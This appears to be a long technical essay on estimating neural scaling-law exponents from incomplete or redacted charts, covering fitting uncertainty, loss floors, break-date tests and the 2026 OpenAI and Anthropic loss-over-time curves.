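If readers know the compute ratios but not the losses, they can still see on a linear loss axis how far each model's loss is below the previous model's, and the shape of the curve depends on α.

Take three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Let R be the reducible loss of the smallest, and let r = 10^(−α), the factor by which each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss. The three reducible losses are R, R·r and R·r². The total fall is R(1 − r²), and the fall from the smallest model to the middle one is R(1 − r). The middle model's share of the total fall, m, is therefore

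m = (1 − r)/(1 − r²) = 1/(1 + r)

and solving for the exponent gives

α = −log₁₀(1/m − 1)

E drops out of every difference between losses, and R cancels. A reader can measure m with a ruler, so α is identifiable even when the loss axis has no numbers.

Unfortunately, m hardly changes with α. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same amount, the middle model would be exactly halfway down, with m = 0.5 and α = 0. At α = 0.05, m is 0.529, and at α = 0.15 it is only 0.585. The exponent can be estimated only from how far m is from 0.5.

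If a reader measures 0.529 and could be wrong by 0.02 either way, α could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.085. Halving the reducible loss takes about 3,500 times the compute if α is 0.085 and about 10^20 times if it is 0.015. The reader could still tell an exponent of 0.05 from one of 0.15, for which the same error gives a range of 0.114 to 0.186, but could not use the measurement to price the next training run.

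Variation in the models themselves can easily cause larger errors than careful digitizing does. If the total fall covers 300 pixels, misplacing the middle point by one pixel changes m by 0.003 and α by about 0.006. With a floor of 0.50 and α = 0.05, three models might have losses of 0.9000, 0.8565 and 0.8177. A chance difference in training that changed the middle loss by 0.0016 would move m by 0.02. If a laboratory rounded these losses to 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, the middle loss would be exactly halfway between the other two and the formula would give α = 0.

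A wider range of compute narrows the estimate of α, because the curve bends more over it. If the three models span six orders of magnitude instead of two, the same error of 0.02 leaves α between 0.038 and 0.062.

### Why restoring the loss numbers barely helps

Restoring the axis numbers would add very little information. A reader who doesn't know E or A must estimate both, and changing them shifts and stretches the curve vertically, just as changing the axis numbers would. The reader must still estimate the exponent α from the curve's bend. In the three-model example, the numbers only rule out a floor below zero, which raises the lower limit for α from 0.015 to 0.021.

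Once the reader knows E, the numbers for two models are enough to calculate α. In the example, the largest and smallest models give α = 0.050 when E = 0.50. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this approach needs an extremely accurate E, which researchers often can't get without first fitting the whole curve. In the example, α would be 0.039 if the reader took E to be 0.40, and 0.070 if the reader took it to be 0.60.

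Drawing a straight line through the total loss on logarithmic axes assumes that the floor, E, is zero. The slope at any point is then α·(L − E)/L instead of α. Between the smallest and largest models in the example, it averages 0.021, less than half the true exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six of the openly available Pythia models with and without a floor, the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without a floor had almost ten times the mean squared error. Leaving out the floor also explains part of the gap between the 2020 and Chinchilla exponents. Nearly all the studies examined in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* give an exponent of about 0.05 when fitted without a floor.

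Some researchers now deliberately leave the loss floor, E, out of the initial fit. *Skaling* (2026) fits the differences in loss between pairs of training runs, in which E cancels, and estimates E only afterward. For the Chinchilla formula, this reduced most of the extrapolation errors, which suggests that a badly estimated floor had been distorting the other constants. A chart that hides the zero of its loss axis still shows all the differences in loss between its runs.

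Even researchers with complete data can fail to determine the irreducible loss. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, found that setting this loss anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 made a negligible difference to the quality of the fit. The best fit gave a value near zero, although the task must have had some irreducible error.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity matters for forecasts, using data with no missing labels. On artificial data, two curves with misfit within 1% of the minimum implied a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed for the same loss, at 300 times the largest training compute. For four published sets of training runs, the compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fit at least as well as the one from a standard fitting procedure, partly because the procedure had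 not found the best fit.

The calculation from m also assumes that the scaling law has only one power term. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* needed two power terms and a floor to fit its own training runs. If a laboratory's curve has the same form, its bend depends on both exponents. Very small models can fall below the range where the power law holds and perform little better than a crude guess, and including one would also change the bend.

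### Publishing an exponent without a budget

The exponent α doesn't depend on K, so a laboratory can publish it without revealing its compute budget. A chart of relative compute looks the same whether the largest run used 10^24 or 10^27 operations.

Relative units also hide how efficient the laboratory's methods are. If a better method needs a third of the compute at every scale, the factor of 3 can't be separated from K. A rival therefore can't tell whether a low loss came from a better method or from many chips, though it might if the curve showed absolute compute.

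A rival could try to estimate K by assuming that the laboratory's A is the same as its own, but the estimate would be very unreliable because K depends on A raised to the power 1/α. At α = 0.05, a 10% error in A changes K by a factor of nearly seven. The greater risk is that the compute of one plotted model becomes public, because that reveals the compute of all the others. A laboratory worried about this can leave its flagship models off the chart and plot only small experimental runs, which would also keep rivals from seeing how much larger each new flagship is than the last.

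The exponent may be less of a secret than laboratories think. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that exponents are nearly universal and that researchers still need to explain the coefficients. It sets the exponents for model size and data at one third each; a fit to 324 training runs that let both vary gave 0.30 and 0.35. Two exponents of one third imply a compute exponent of one sixth (0.167), close to the 0.16 to 0.178 that Barkeshli and colleagues calculated from Chinchilla's data by different methods. If the pattern holds for frontier models, a laboratory that published α would tell its rivals little they didn't already know, and the relative units would still hide its coefficients.

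Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, however, are evidence against universality. When they trained small models on artificial text, the exponent for model size was about 0.98 for text generated from the statistics of adjacent token pairs and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer language model. The exponent can therefore depend heavily on the text, at least when the text is much simpler than ordinary language. Outsiders still have good reason to want a laboratory's own exponent, and the need to keep a budget secret does not by itself justify withholding it.

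### Benchmark scores on the vertical axis

Many redacted charts plot benchmark scores instead of loss. A score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising in a straight line as compute grows. A common model is the logistic S-curve

score = 100/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, x₀ is the point where the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The slope at 50% is 25k percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

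If k is 0.8, that slope is 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who extends it in a straight line from 50% expects to reach 90% with 100 times the compute and 99% with about 280 times. On the S-curve, reaching 90% takes about 560 times the compute, and reaching 99% takes about 550,000 times. The straight line would also pass 100% at about 320 times the compute.

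There is almost no sign of this in data from the middle of the range. Between 20% and 80%, the S-curve stays within about 1.7 percentage points of a straight line drawn between those two points, a difference that could easily be missed with only a handful of test results. The same data also can't show whether the curve will level off near 100% or at some lower score.

An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so a comparison of slopes must account for the range of scores over which each was measured. Ord's two o1 slopes, measured from 33% to 66% and from 20% to 80%, differ by a factor of 1.8. If both are parts of logistic curves, their steepness parameters, k, differ by a factor of 2.02, which supports Ord's decision to round the ratio to 2.

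Readers can also learn more from a chart if the plotted models overlap in compute. One chart of scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark had numbers on its cost axis, but the low-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. Forethought points out in its essay that OpenAI never showed the two systems at the same cost, so readers couldn't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of more compute.

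Changing the vertical scale can make scores easier to extrapolate. For HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems instead of the percentages themselves. With its sign reversed, this average fell approximately as a power of compute. The pass rate approaches 100% as the average approaches zero, so the prediction can't exceed 100%. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results well for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

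To calculate the average logarithm of the pass rates, OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems because it could not estimate very low pass rates reliably. An outsider can't repeat the calculation from a chart of overall percentages, because it requires the pass rate for each problem.

The table shows what readers can't recover when each label is missing, assuming noise-free data and a single training recipe. The rows on loss also assume a single power term and enough models to fit it.

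| What the chart omits | What readers can recover | What they can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| The units of compute | α, E, and how many times more compute a lower loss takes | A and the budget in FLOP |
| All numbers and ticks on a logarithmic compute axis | E, α times an unknown stretch, and ratios of exponents between curves on that axis | α, and how many times more compute a lower loss takes |
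| The zero of a linear loss axis, but not its scale | α and the reducible loss | E |
| All numbers on a linear loss axis | α, from the bend in the curve | E, A, and the size of any fall in loss |
| All numbers and ticks on both of these axes | α times an unknown stretch, from the bend | α, E, A and the budget |
| The units of compute, with benchmark scores on the vertical axis | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute, within the range shown | α, the budget, and the slope outside that range |

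## How few data points are too few

Even if a laboratory publishes everything needed in principle to determine a scaling exponent, the estimate can still be uncertain if the chart shows only five models and each lies slightly off the curve. The error depends on the number of models, the range of compute they cover, how far they scatter around the curve, and how accurately their compute is known. With so few models, the error is often large enough to change a compute forecast by a factor of ten or more.

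### The exponent and the floor

On logarithmic axes, a loss curve with exponent α, loss L and floor E has a slope of α(L − E)/L, which can be a small fraction of α. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites Chinchilla's published law as a function of compute, with a floor of 1.69 and two power terms whose exponents are 0.156 and 0.151. Under that formula, a model reaches a loss of 2.0 at about 1.2×10^23 FLOP. Only 0.31 of that loss is reducible, so the slope on the chart is 0.31/2.0, or 15.5%, of the true exponent, and an exponent of 0.155 appears as 0.024.

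Converting the slope back into α requires a value for the floor. With the floor of 1.82 from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the same slope at a loss of 2.0 gives α = 0.27.

More models should help, because the curve flattens as it approaches the floor, but over a short range it flattens very little. Take five models spaced evenly over two orders of magnitude of compute, with E = 1.69, α = 0.155 and a loss of 2.0 for the largest. Their losses are 2.323, 2.219, 2.133, 2.061 and 2.000. Two quite different curves pass within 0.006 of all five:

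| Curve | E | α | Compute needed for a loss of 1.8, relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 1.69 | 0.155 | 800 times |
| Lower floor | 1.50 | 0.109 | About 100 times |
| Higher floor | 1.80 | 0.204 | No amount is enough |

If the losses typically differ from the curve by 0.005, or a quarter of one percent, the standard error of α is about 0.03. If a reader knew the floor exactly, the same five losses would give a standard error of about 0.003. For a reader who doesn't know the floor to get the same precision, the laboratory would have to plot over 80 times as many models in the same range.

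### A slope from five models

Charts of benchmark scores avoid the floor problem in the middle of the range, where a straight line fits well enough. The standard error of the line's slope is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the scores around the line, x is the base-10 logarithm of a model's compute and x̄ is the average of x. For five models spaced evenly over two orders of magnitude, the squared distances from the average add up to 2.5. If the scores scatter by 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2/√2.5, or about 1.26 points per tenfold increase in compute.

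A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side when there are many models, but 3.18 when there are only five, because the reader also has to estimate the scatter from those five points. With five models and a slope of 16.5 points, which takes a score from 33% to 66% as on OpenAI's o1 chart, the interval runs from about 12.5 to 20.5 points.

The slope is in an exponent, so the interval for compute is much wider. Going from 20% to 80% takes 10^(60/slope) times the compute, which is about 850 times at the upper end of the slope's interval, 4,300 times at the center, and 63,000 times at the lower end. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within this range, as is 1,000. The five models and the scatter of 2 points are assumptions for illustration, not measurements from OpenAI's chart.

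With the same slope, scatter and range of compute, the number of models makes this difference:

| Number of models | 95% interval for the slope | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 to 34.5 | 55 times, with no upper limit |
| 4 | 10.7 to 22.3 | 490 to 390,000 times |
| 5 | 12.5 to 20.5 | 850 to 63,000 times |
| 10 | 14.2 to 18.8 | 1,600 to 17,000 times |
| 20 | 15.0 to 18.0 | 2,100 to 10,000 times |

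Three models are too few, since they don't rule out a slope of zero. Five are much better, mostly because they give the reader a usable estimate of the scatter. Beyond five, the range of compute matters more than the number of models. Five models spread over four orders of magnitude of compute give an interval of 1,700 to 14,000 times, slightly narrower than the interval from ten models spread over two. The scatter also matters a lot. If it were 4 points instead of 2, five models spread over two orders of magnitude would give an interval of 280 to 13 million times.

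Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) has an interactive version of this kind of exercise for loss curves. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), readers can change the precision of the losses, the noise and the range of the fit, and see that small changes produce completely different forecasts. Like the table above, the simulation can show how sensitive a fit is to noise, but not how noisy a laboratory's real results are.

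### When the compute figures are themselves estimates

The formula for the slope assumes that the reader knows each model's compute exactly. Outsiders usually have only estimates, and errors in those estimates widen the interval and make the fitted line too shallow on average.

Errors in compute move points sideways on the chart without changing their losses. The estimates therefore cover a wider range than the true values do, while the total fall in loss stays the same, so the loss seems to fall more slowly. With many models and independent errors, the fitted slope is

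true slope × V / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true log compute and σ² is the variance of the errors in it. For models spread evenly over two orders of magnitude, V is 2²/12, or 0.333. If one standard deviation of error is a factor of 3, σ is log₁₀ 3 = 0.477 and σ² is 0.228. The fitted slope is then 0.333/0.561, or about 59%, of the true one.

A true exponent of 0.15 would look like 0.089. A forecaster would conclude that halving the reducible loss takes about 2,400 times the compute, when it really takes about 100.

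Epoch AI's confidence grades for its compute estimates give a sense of how much errors in those estimates flatten fitted slopes. The grades are 90% intervals, so a factor of 3 in them represents a smaller error than a factor of 3 at one standard deviation. Across models spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, slopes would shrink to about 80% of their true value if every model were graded "Confident", 47% if all were "Likely" and 29% if all were "Speculative".

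A forecaster who knows the size of the errors in the compute estimates can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by the fraction of the true slope that remains, but this widens the interval by the same proportion. Data covering a wider range of compute are a better remedy. Over four orders of magnitude, factor-of-3 errors leave the fitted slope at 85% of its true value.

The correction can also be wrong, because it assumes that each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error. If the estimator has already pulled uncertain guesses toward a plausible average, the true values may scatter around the estimates instead, and the slope needs no correction. The 59% is also only an average, and with only five models the errors may by chance make the slope steeper.

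Improvements in a laboratory's training recipe usually make the line too steep instead, but a forecaster has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Tests on published models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested how well scaling laws predict the loss of larger models. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each test they set aside the largest models in a family, fitted the law to smaller ones, and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss.

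The best error they typically got was about 4%. They don't think anyone should expect much better, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to about 4%. The laws are still worth fitting, because assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

A 4% error is large compared with the differences that forecasters care about. At GPT-4's loss of 0.91, it comes to 0.036, almost half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error also grows when a forecaster converts it into compute. On the true curve in the five-model example, lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.92 takes about seven times the compute, so a prediction that is 4% too low could make a run look as if it had seven times its actual compute.

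Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a scaling law and say that the models can be small. But five models in their tests supplied far more than five data points, because each contributed losses from many stages of its training. Laws fitted only to the end of training predicted much worse. Leaving out the very beginning of training improved predictions. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. The researchers also knew the size and token count of every model, and the models in a family shared an architecture and training data. A laboratory's chart usually has one point per model, with no guarantee that the models share an architecture and training data.

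One unlucky model can also spoil a small set. In the Pythia family, predictions got worse when the fit included certain models, even if larger ones were added too, and recovered once there were enough others to dilute them. Choshen and colleagues tried and failed to detect such models with cross-validation, which tests how well part of the data predicts the rest. An outsider with five points on a chart can't easily tell whether one of them came from an unlucky run.

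### A bias that remains without noise

Training more models narrows the uncertainty interval around an estimate, but it doesn't correct a biased method. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a bias in a popular method for dividing compute between model size and training text. Researchers who use it train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of size, and take the lowest point as the best size. They repeat this at several compute budgets and draw a line through the best sizes.

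Czech and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with no noise. When loss fell at the same rate with model size as with data, the method gave exactly the right answer. When the rates differed, the true curve was lopsided, so its lowest point was not where the parabola put it. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the error in the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP was 0.3% if the trial models ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% if they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. With exponents in a ratio of three to one, the wider range gave an error of 23%.

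The parabola misses the best size by the same factor at every budget, so the line shifts without changing slope and the allocation exponent (not α) is still correct. The exponent becomes wrong if the trial sizes drift away from the best size as budgets grow, which can easily happen because nobody knows the best size in advance.

Czech and colleagues digitized the points in Meta's figure for Llama 3. Their parabola fit gave a token exponent of 0.537, the same as Meta's, which suggests that they read the figure accurately. But the parabola fit also gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole loss formula did. If the direct fit is right, a 3.8×10^25 FLOP run planned with parabolas wastes 6.5% of its compute.

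Czech and colleagues put the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at 50% of its peak speed. The estimate seems to use the chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit peak, the cost would be about twice as high.

Most of the error came from how Meta had placed its trial sizes. In a simulation with Llama 3's exponents and deliberately drifting sizes, only 0.2% of the compute was wasted. When Czech and colleagues removed badly centered or barely curved sets of points from the real data, the two methods nearly agreed. An outsider who sees only the published exponent can't make this check, and a confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem either.

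### Bootstraps, profile likelihood and priors

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval on a scaling exponent. The analyst draws a new set of models at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the exponent estimates is the interval. This works well for a large set, such as the 240 points in the Chinchilla audit, and the analyst doesn't need to know the size of the noise.

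Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by refitting the curve to random sets of models drawn with replacement, is unreliable with only five models. About 58% of the sets contain three or fewer different models, and a curve with three unknowns (E, A and α) can usually pass exactly through three points. Most of the refits therefore give no information about how widely the models scatter around the curve. An analyst can avoid this by generating artificial losses around the fitted curve instead of redrawing the models, but then has to assume how large the noise is.

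Profile likelihood is better suited to a handful of points. The analyst fixes α at some value, finds the E and A that fit best, and records how well the curve fits. The analyst repeats this for many values of α and keeps every value whose fit is not much worse than the best. If the noise variance is known, the usual 95% cutoff is a rise of 3.84 in the sum of squared errors divided by that variance.

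In the example with five losses and typical errors of 0.005, the method keeps values of α from about 0.10 to 0.21, with floors from about 1.4 to 1.8. Halving the reducible loss could take from 27 to 1,000 times as much compute. The interval for the floor extends about twice as far below the true value of 1.69 as above it. A standard error would not show this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

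The calculation is easy because, once α is fixed, E and A come from an ordinary straight-line fit of L against C^(−α). Czech and colleagues use the same shortcut to fit the full Chinchilla formula, searching only over the exponents for size and data. They show that this helps because, even with perfect data, changing the constants A and B barely changes the fit, so a program searching for all five constants at once can stop before finding them.

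Unlike the bootstrap and profile likelihood, a Bayesian prior adds information, because it combines the chart with evidence from other models. Suppose a laboratory's five points give α = 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, while open models suggest 0.16 with a standard error of 0.02. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 0.14, with a standard error of 0.017. The interval is much narrower than the one from the five points alone, but more than two thirds of the weight comes from models that the laboratory didn't train.

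That is an improvement only if the models are similar enough. Choshen and colleagues tested the idea by borrowing the two constants for model size from earlier work and estimating only the rest from the new family. For the OLMo family, predictions from 1-billion-parameter models came within 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss. For OPT, predictions of the 175-billion-parameter model's loss were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when based on models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. An outsider wouldn't know beforehand whether the errors for a new family would be as small as OLMo's or as large as OPT's.

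The constants also vary together across families. Choshen and colleagues found that three combinations of the five constants explained 99.49% of the variation, and that families with a larger exponent for size also had a larger A. The link between the exponent and A is partly geometric, because A is the size term for a hypothetical model with one parameter, and a steeper curve through the real models gives a larger value there. A prior that links the two constants still leaves less to estimate from a few points, although the relationship was different for an encoder-decoder model and for some families trained on repeated data.

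A prior on the floor would be the most valuable, since not knowing the floor causes most of the uncertainty in α, but it is also the hardest to take from other studies. As *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* notes, the floor includes the unpredictability of the text itself, so a floor estimated on web pages can't be used for OpenAI's own code.

### Break dates chosen after the fact

A forecaster can test whether progress has sped up by fitting two straight lines joined at a date. If the forecaster picks the date in advance, an ordinary significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Trying every date and keeping the best fit raises that rate, because random scatter has more chances to look like a change. Ten independent tries would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower,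 but still well above 5%. The search also tends to exaggerate the speed-up, because it picks out the date at which scatter adds most to the difference between the slopes.

Some statistical tests account for the search for a break date. The Quandt–Andrews test, which is common in economics, calculates the statistic at every permitted date and compares the largest value with a stricter cutoff. In a standard case, where one coefficient can change and dates in the first and last 15% of the data are excluded, the cutoff rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. The Davies test instead gives an upper limit on the probability that the best result would be at least this strong by chance.

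Both tests rely on approximations that work best with a lot of data, so simulation is safer with only a dozen models. The forecaster fits one straight line, generates thousands of artificial datasets that scatter around it, finds the best break in each, and counts how often that break improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data.

Forecasters of AI progress often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead, which penalizes a model for each extra constant. A break adds two constants, the date and the change in slope, so with n data points the BIC accepts one if

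n × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) > 2 × ln n

where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared misses for one line and for two joined lines. For 13 models the right side is 5.1. Even with a date fixed in advance, pure noise would pass that threshold about 5% of the time, so it passes more often when the date comes from a search.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, used the BIC to compare one line with two joined lines as fits to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Two lines fitted better, with a break in about February or March 2024. The post then repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, and two lines still fitted better.

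Refitting with a fifth of the data dropped each time shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. It doesn't correct for the search for a break, because each smaller dataset keeps most of the scatter that may have produced the break. A commenter with experience of such fits predicted that the break date would be unstable. In the refits, the middle 90% of dates ran from the beginning of 2023 to about May 2024. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because dropping a fifth of the data reproduces only about half of the sampling error for a well-behaved estimate.

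The date mattered because the author was using it to find a cause. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024, months after the estimated break, and several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. Another commenter suggested fitting separate lines to reasoning models and the rest. The author did this and thought the result was good evidence that reasoning explained the change.

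Epoch AI found that separating reasoning models from other models worked best across the three measures on which it detected a speed-up. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as the others. This split avoids having to search for the date when progress sped up, but Epoch AI chose it already knowing that reasoning models had done unusually well.

Epoch AI tested how well curves predicted new data, to avoid favoring those that only fit existing data well. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, starting with at least four or five points, predicted the later scores, then added one more point and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also checked whether removing single observations or blocks of data changed which curve ranked first, but it describes this check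 as approximate and not a formal test.

Too little data can also hide a real change in trend. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models and says it had limited power to detect a change.

The most convincing way to test for a break is to name its date and then wait for new models. If that would take too long, the forecaster can take the date from an event outside the data, as dprkay did by placing a jump in the AECI scores at the arrival of Mythos.

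## Whether loss plotted against time reveals how training scales

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show when each model appeared but not how much compute went into it, so a forecaster who finds a break in the trend will have a hard time explaining it. The steepness of such a curve is the product of the scaling exponent, the growth rate of the company's effective compute, and the loss's remaining distance above its floor, and readers can see only that product, not the separate factors.

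### The two curves

OpenAI's curve, from November 22, 2026, covers 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out dataset (text kept out of training) from its own codebase. According to Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, OpenAI favored such internal data when it developed GPT-4.5 because large models' training text often includes public test questions.

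Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives a loss of about 0.76 for an unnamed later model, alongside the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan's reply included losses for four more OpenAI models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists:

| Model | Released | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
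| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| Unnamed model | 2026 | 0.76 |

Anthropic's curve, from December 4, starts with Claude 1 in 2023. It ends with three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the November model's loss is much lower. Anthropic used its own code as the test text, so readers can't compare the two companies' losses directly. oaoage reports that readers can compare the slopes, but the slopes also depend partly on the text because α and E do.

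On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less. This is a rare absolute figure, but only an upper limit for an unspecified majority of the models. Two models below the limit could have used nearly the same compute or amounts that differ by a factor of 50, and fitting a scaling law requires knowing the ratio between them.

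### METR's two slopes

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's points, excluding the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

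The ratio is very sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is small. If the later slope is 0.156, the speed-up is fourfold with an earlier slope of 0.039 and tenfold with one of 0.016. Those two earlier slopes differ by only 0.023 a year, about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in at most about 15 months, at least roughly three times the fitted slope. From GPT-4 to o3, it fell by only 0.008 in two years. If the earlier line ran only from GPT-4 to o3, the loss would now appear to be falling 40 times as fast.

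The flat stretch doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's pretraining research had stalled. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built the two reasoning models on GPT-4o's base model or a close relative of it. Each release adds a point to the curve even if OpenAI did no new pretraining for it, so someone fitting a scaling law would learn about as much from one of these models as from all three.

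GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than models released around the same time, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss about a year later. The first part of the 2026 decline therefore only returned OpenAI's releases to the level GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. The further drop to GPT-6.2 Astra was new progress.

METR has also looked at Anthropic's curve. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

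### Why the slope doesn't give the exponent

The scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) says nothing about time, but a forecaster can add time by letting the effective compute C grow at a continuous rate g. The loss then falls at the rate

−dL/dt = α·g·(L − E)

and effective compute grows by a factor of e^g each year. METR's fit supplies the left side of the equation for each period. The three quantities on the right are all unknown, apart from L itself.

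The table shows what METR's two slopes imply for different values of α and the reducible loss, L − E. These values are illustrative, since OpenAI has published neither.

| α | L − E | α·(L − E) | Yearly growth in effective compute at 0.022 | Yearly growth at 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 4.3-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 2.1-fold | 180-fold |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 1.6-fold | 32-fold |
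| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 1.3-fold | 5.7-fold |

The loss curve alone fits a 33,000-fold increase in effective compute in a year, which no company can achieve, as well as it fits a 5.7-fold increase, which is quite ordinary. Adding more models to the curve wouldn't help much, because g can change from one model to the next, so any bend in the curve could come from a change in g.

The figures in the table are also rates at a single moment. As the loss approaches the floor, effective compute has to grow faster to keep the loss falling at the same speed. If the reducible loss starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.156 over a year, then with α = 0.05 the company needs 2.4 million times the effective compute by the end, instead of 33,000 times. If it starts at 0.6 and α = 0.15, the company needs 7.4 times instead of 5.7.

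Readers can learn more from the ratio of the two slopes, since α cancels:

g after / g before = 7.1 × (L − E) before / (L − E) after

If the loss averaged about 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it, the ratio is 8.2 with a floor of 0.3 and 9.7 with a floor of 0.6. So if the scaling law did not change, g became roughly eight to ten times as large, whatever α is. Because g is a logarithmic rate, the resulting yearly growth in effective compute depends on where g started. With a ratio of 8.9 (a floor of 0.5), a company whose effective compute had been growing by 30% a year would now be growing it about tenfold a year. If it had been doubling every year, it would now be growing about 470-fold.

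Suppose OpenAI revealed that the model with a loss of 0.76 had 100 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Readers could then calculate α from the two losses, but the result would depend on the floor. It would be 0.06 with a floor of 0.3, 0.10 with 0.5, and 0.14 with 0.6. Readers would also need to trust that "effective compute" was a meaningful way to compare two models trained three and a half years apart on different data.

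### What effective compute is made of

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used public information to separate the growth in effective compute due to better data from the growth due to better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and an open training recipe that included that year's known improvements in architecture and optimization. They then trained models with different combinations of text and recipe, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

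At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of that gain.

These rates can make some rows of the growth table look less likely. If methods improved 1.9-fold a year at OpenAI too, the bottom row (α = 0.15 and a reducible loss of 0.6) would mean that the training compute of its base models shrank by about a third each year before 2026. After February 2026, the same row would mean threefold growth in training compute, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending. The steep part of the curve would then be normal, and the flat part would need explaining. In the top row, the steep part would need explaining, because compute would have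 grown an unremarkable 2.3-fold a year before the break and would have to grow about 17,000-fold after it.

But frontier models are trained with far more than 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about two million times as much. Patel and Han also measured progress with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which they say gave noisier results than measuring loss would have. Data that helps a small model answer such questions may do little to lower its loss on OpenAI's code.

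Avoiding loss was reasonable, because loss on a fixed test text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data. A model scores better if its training data resembles the test. OpenAI's curve has this problem, since the company surely changed its training data between 2022 and 2026.

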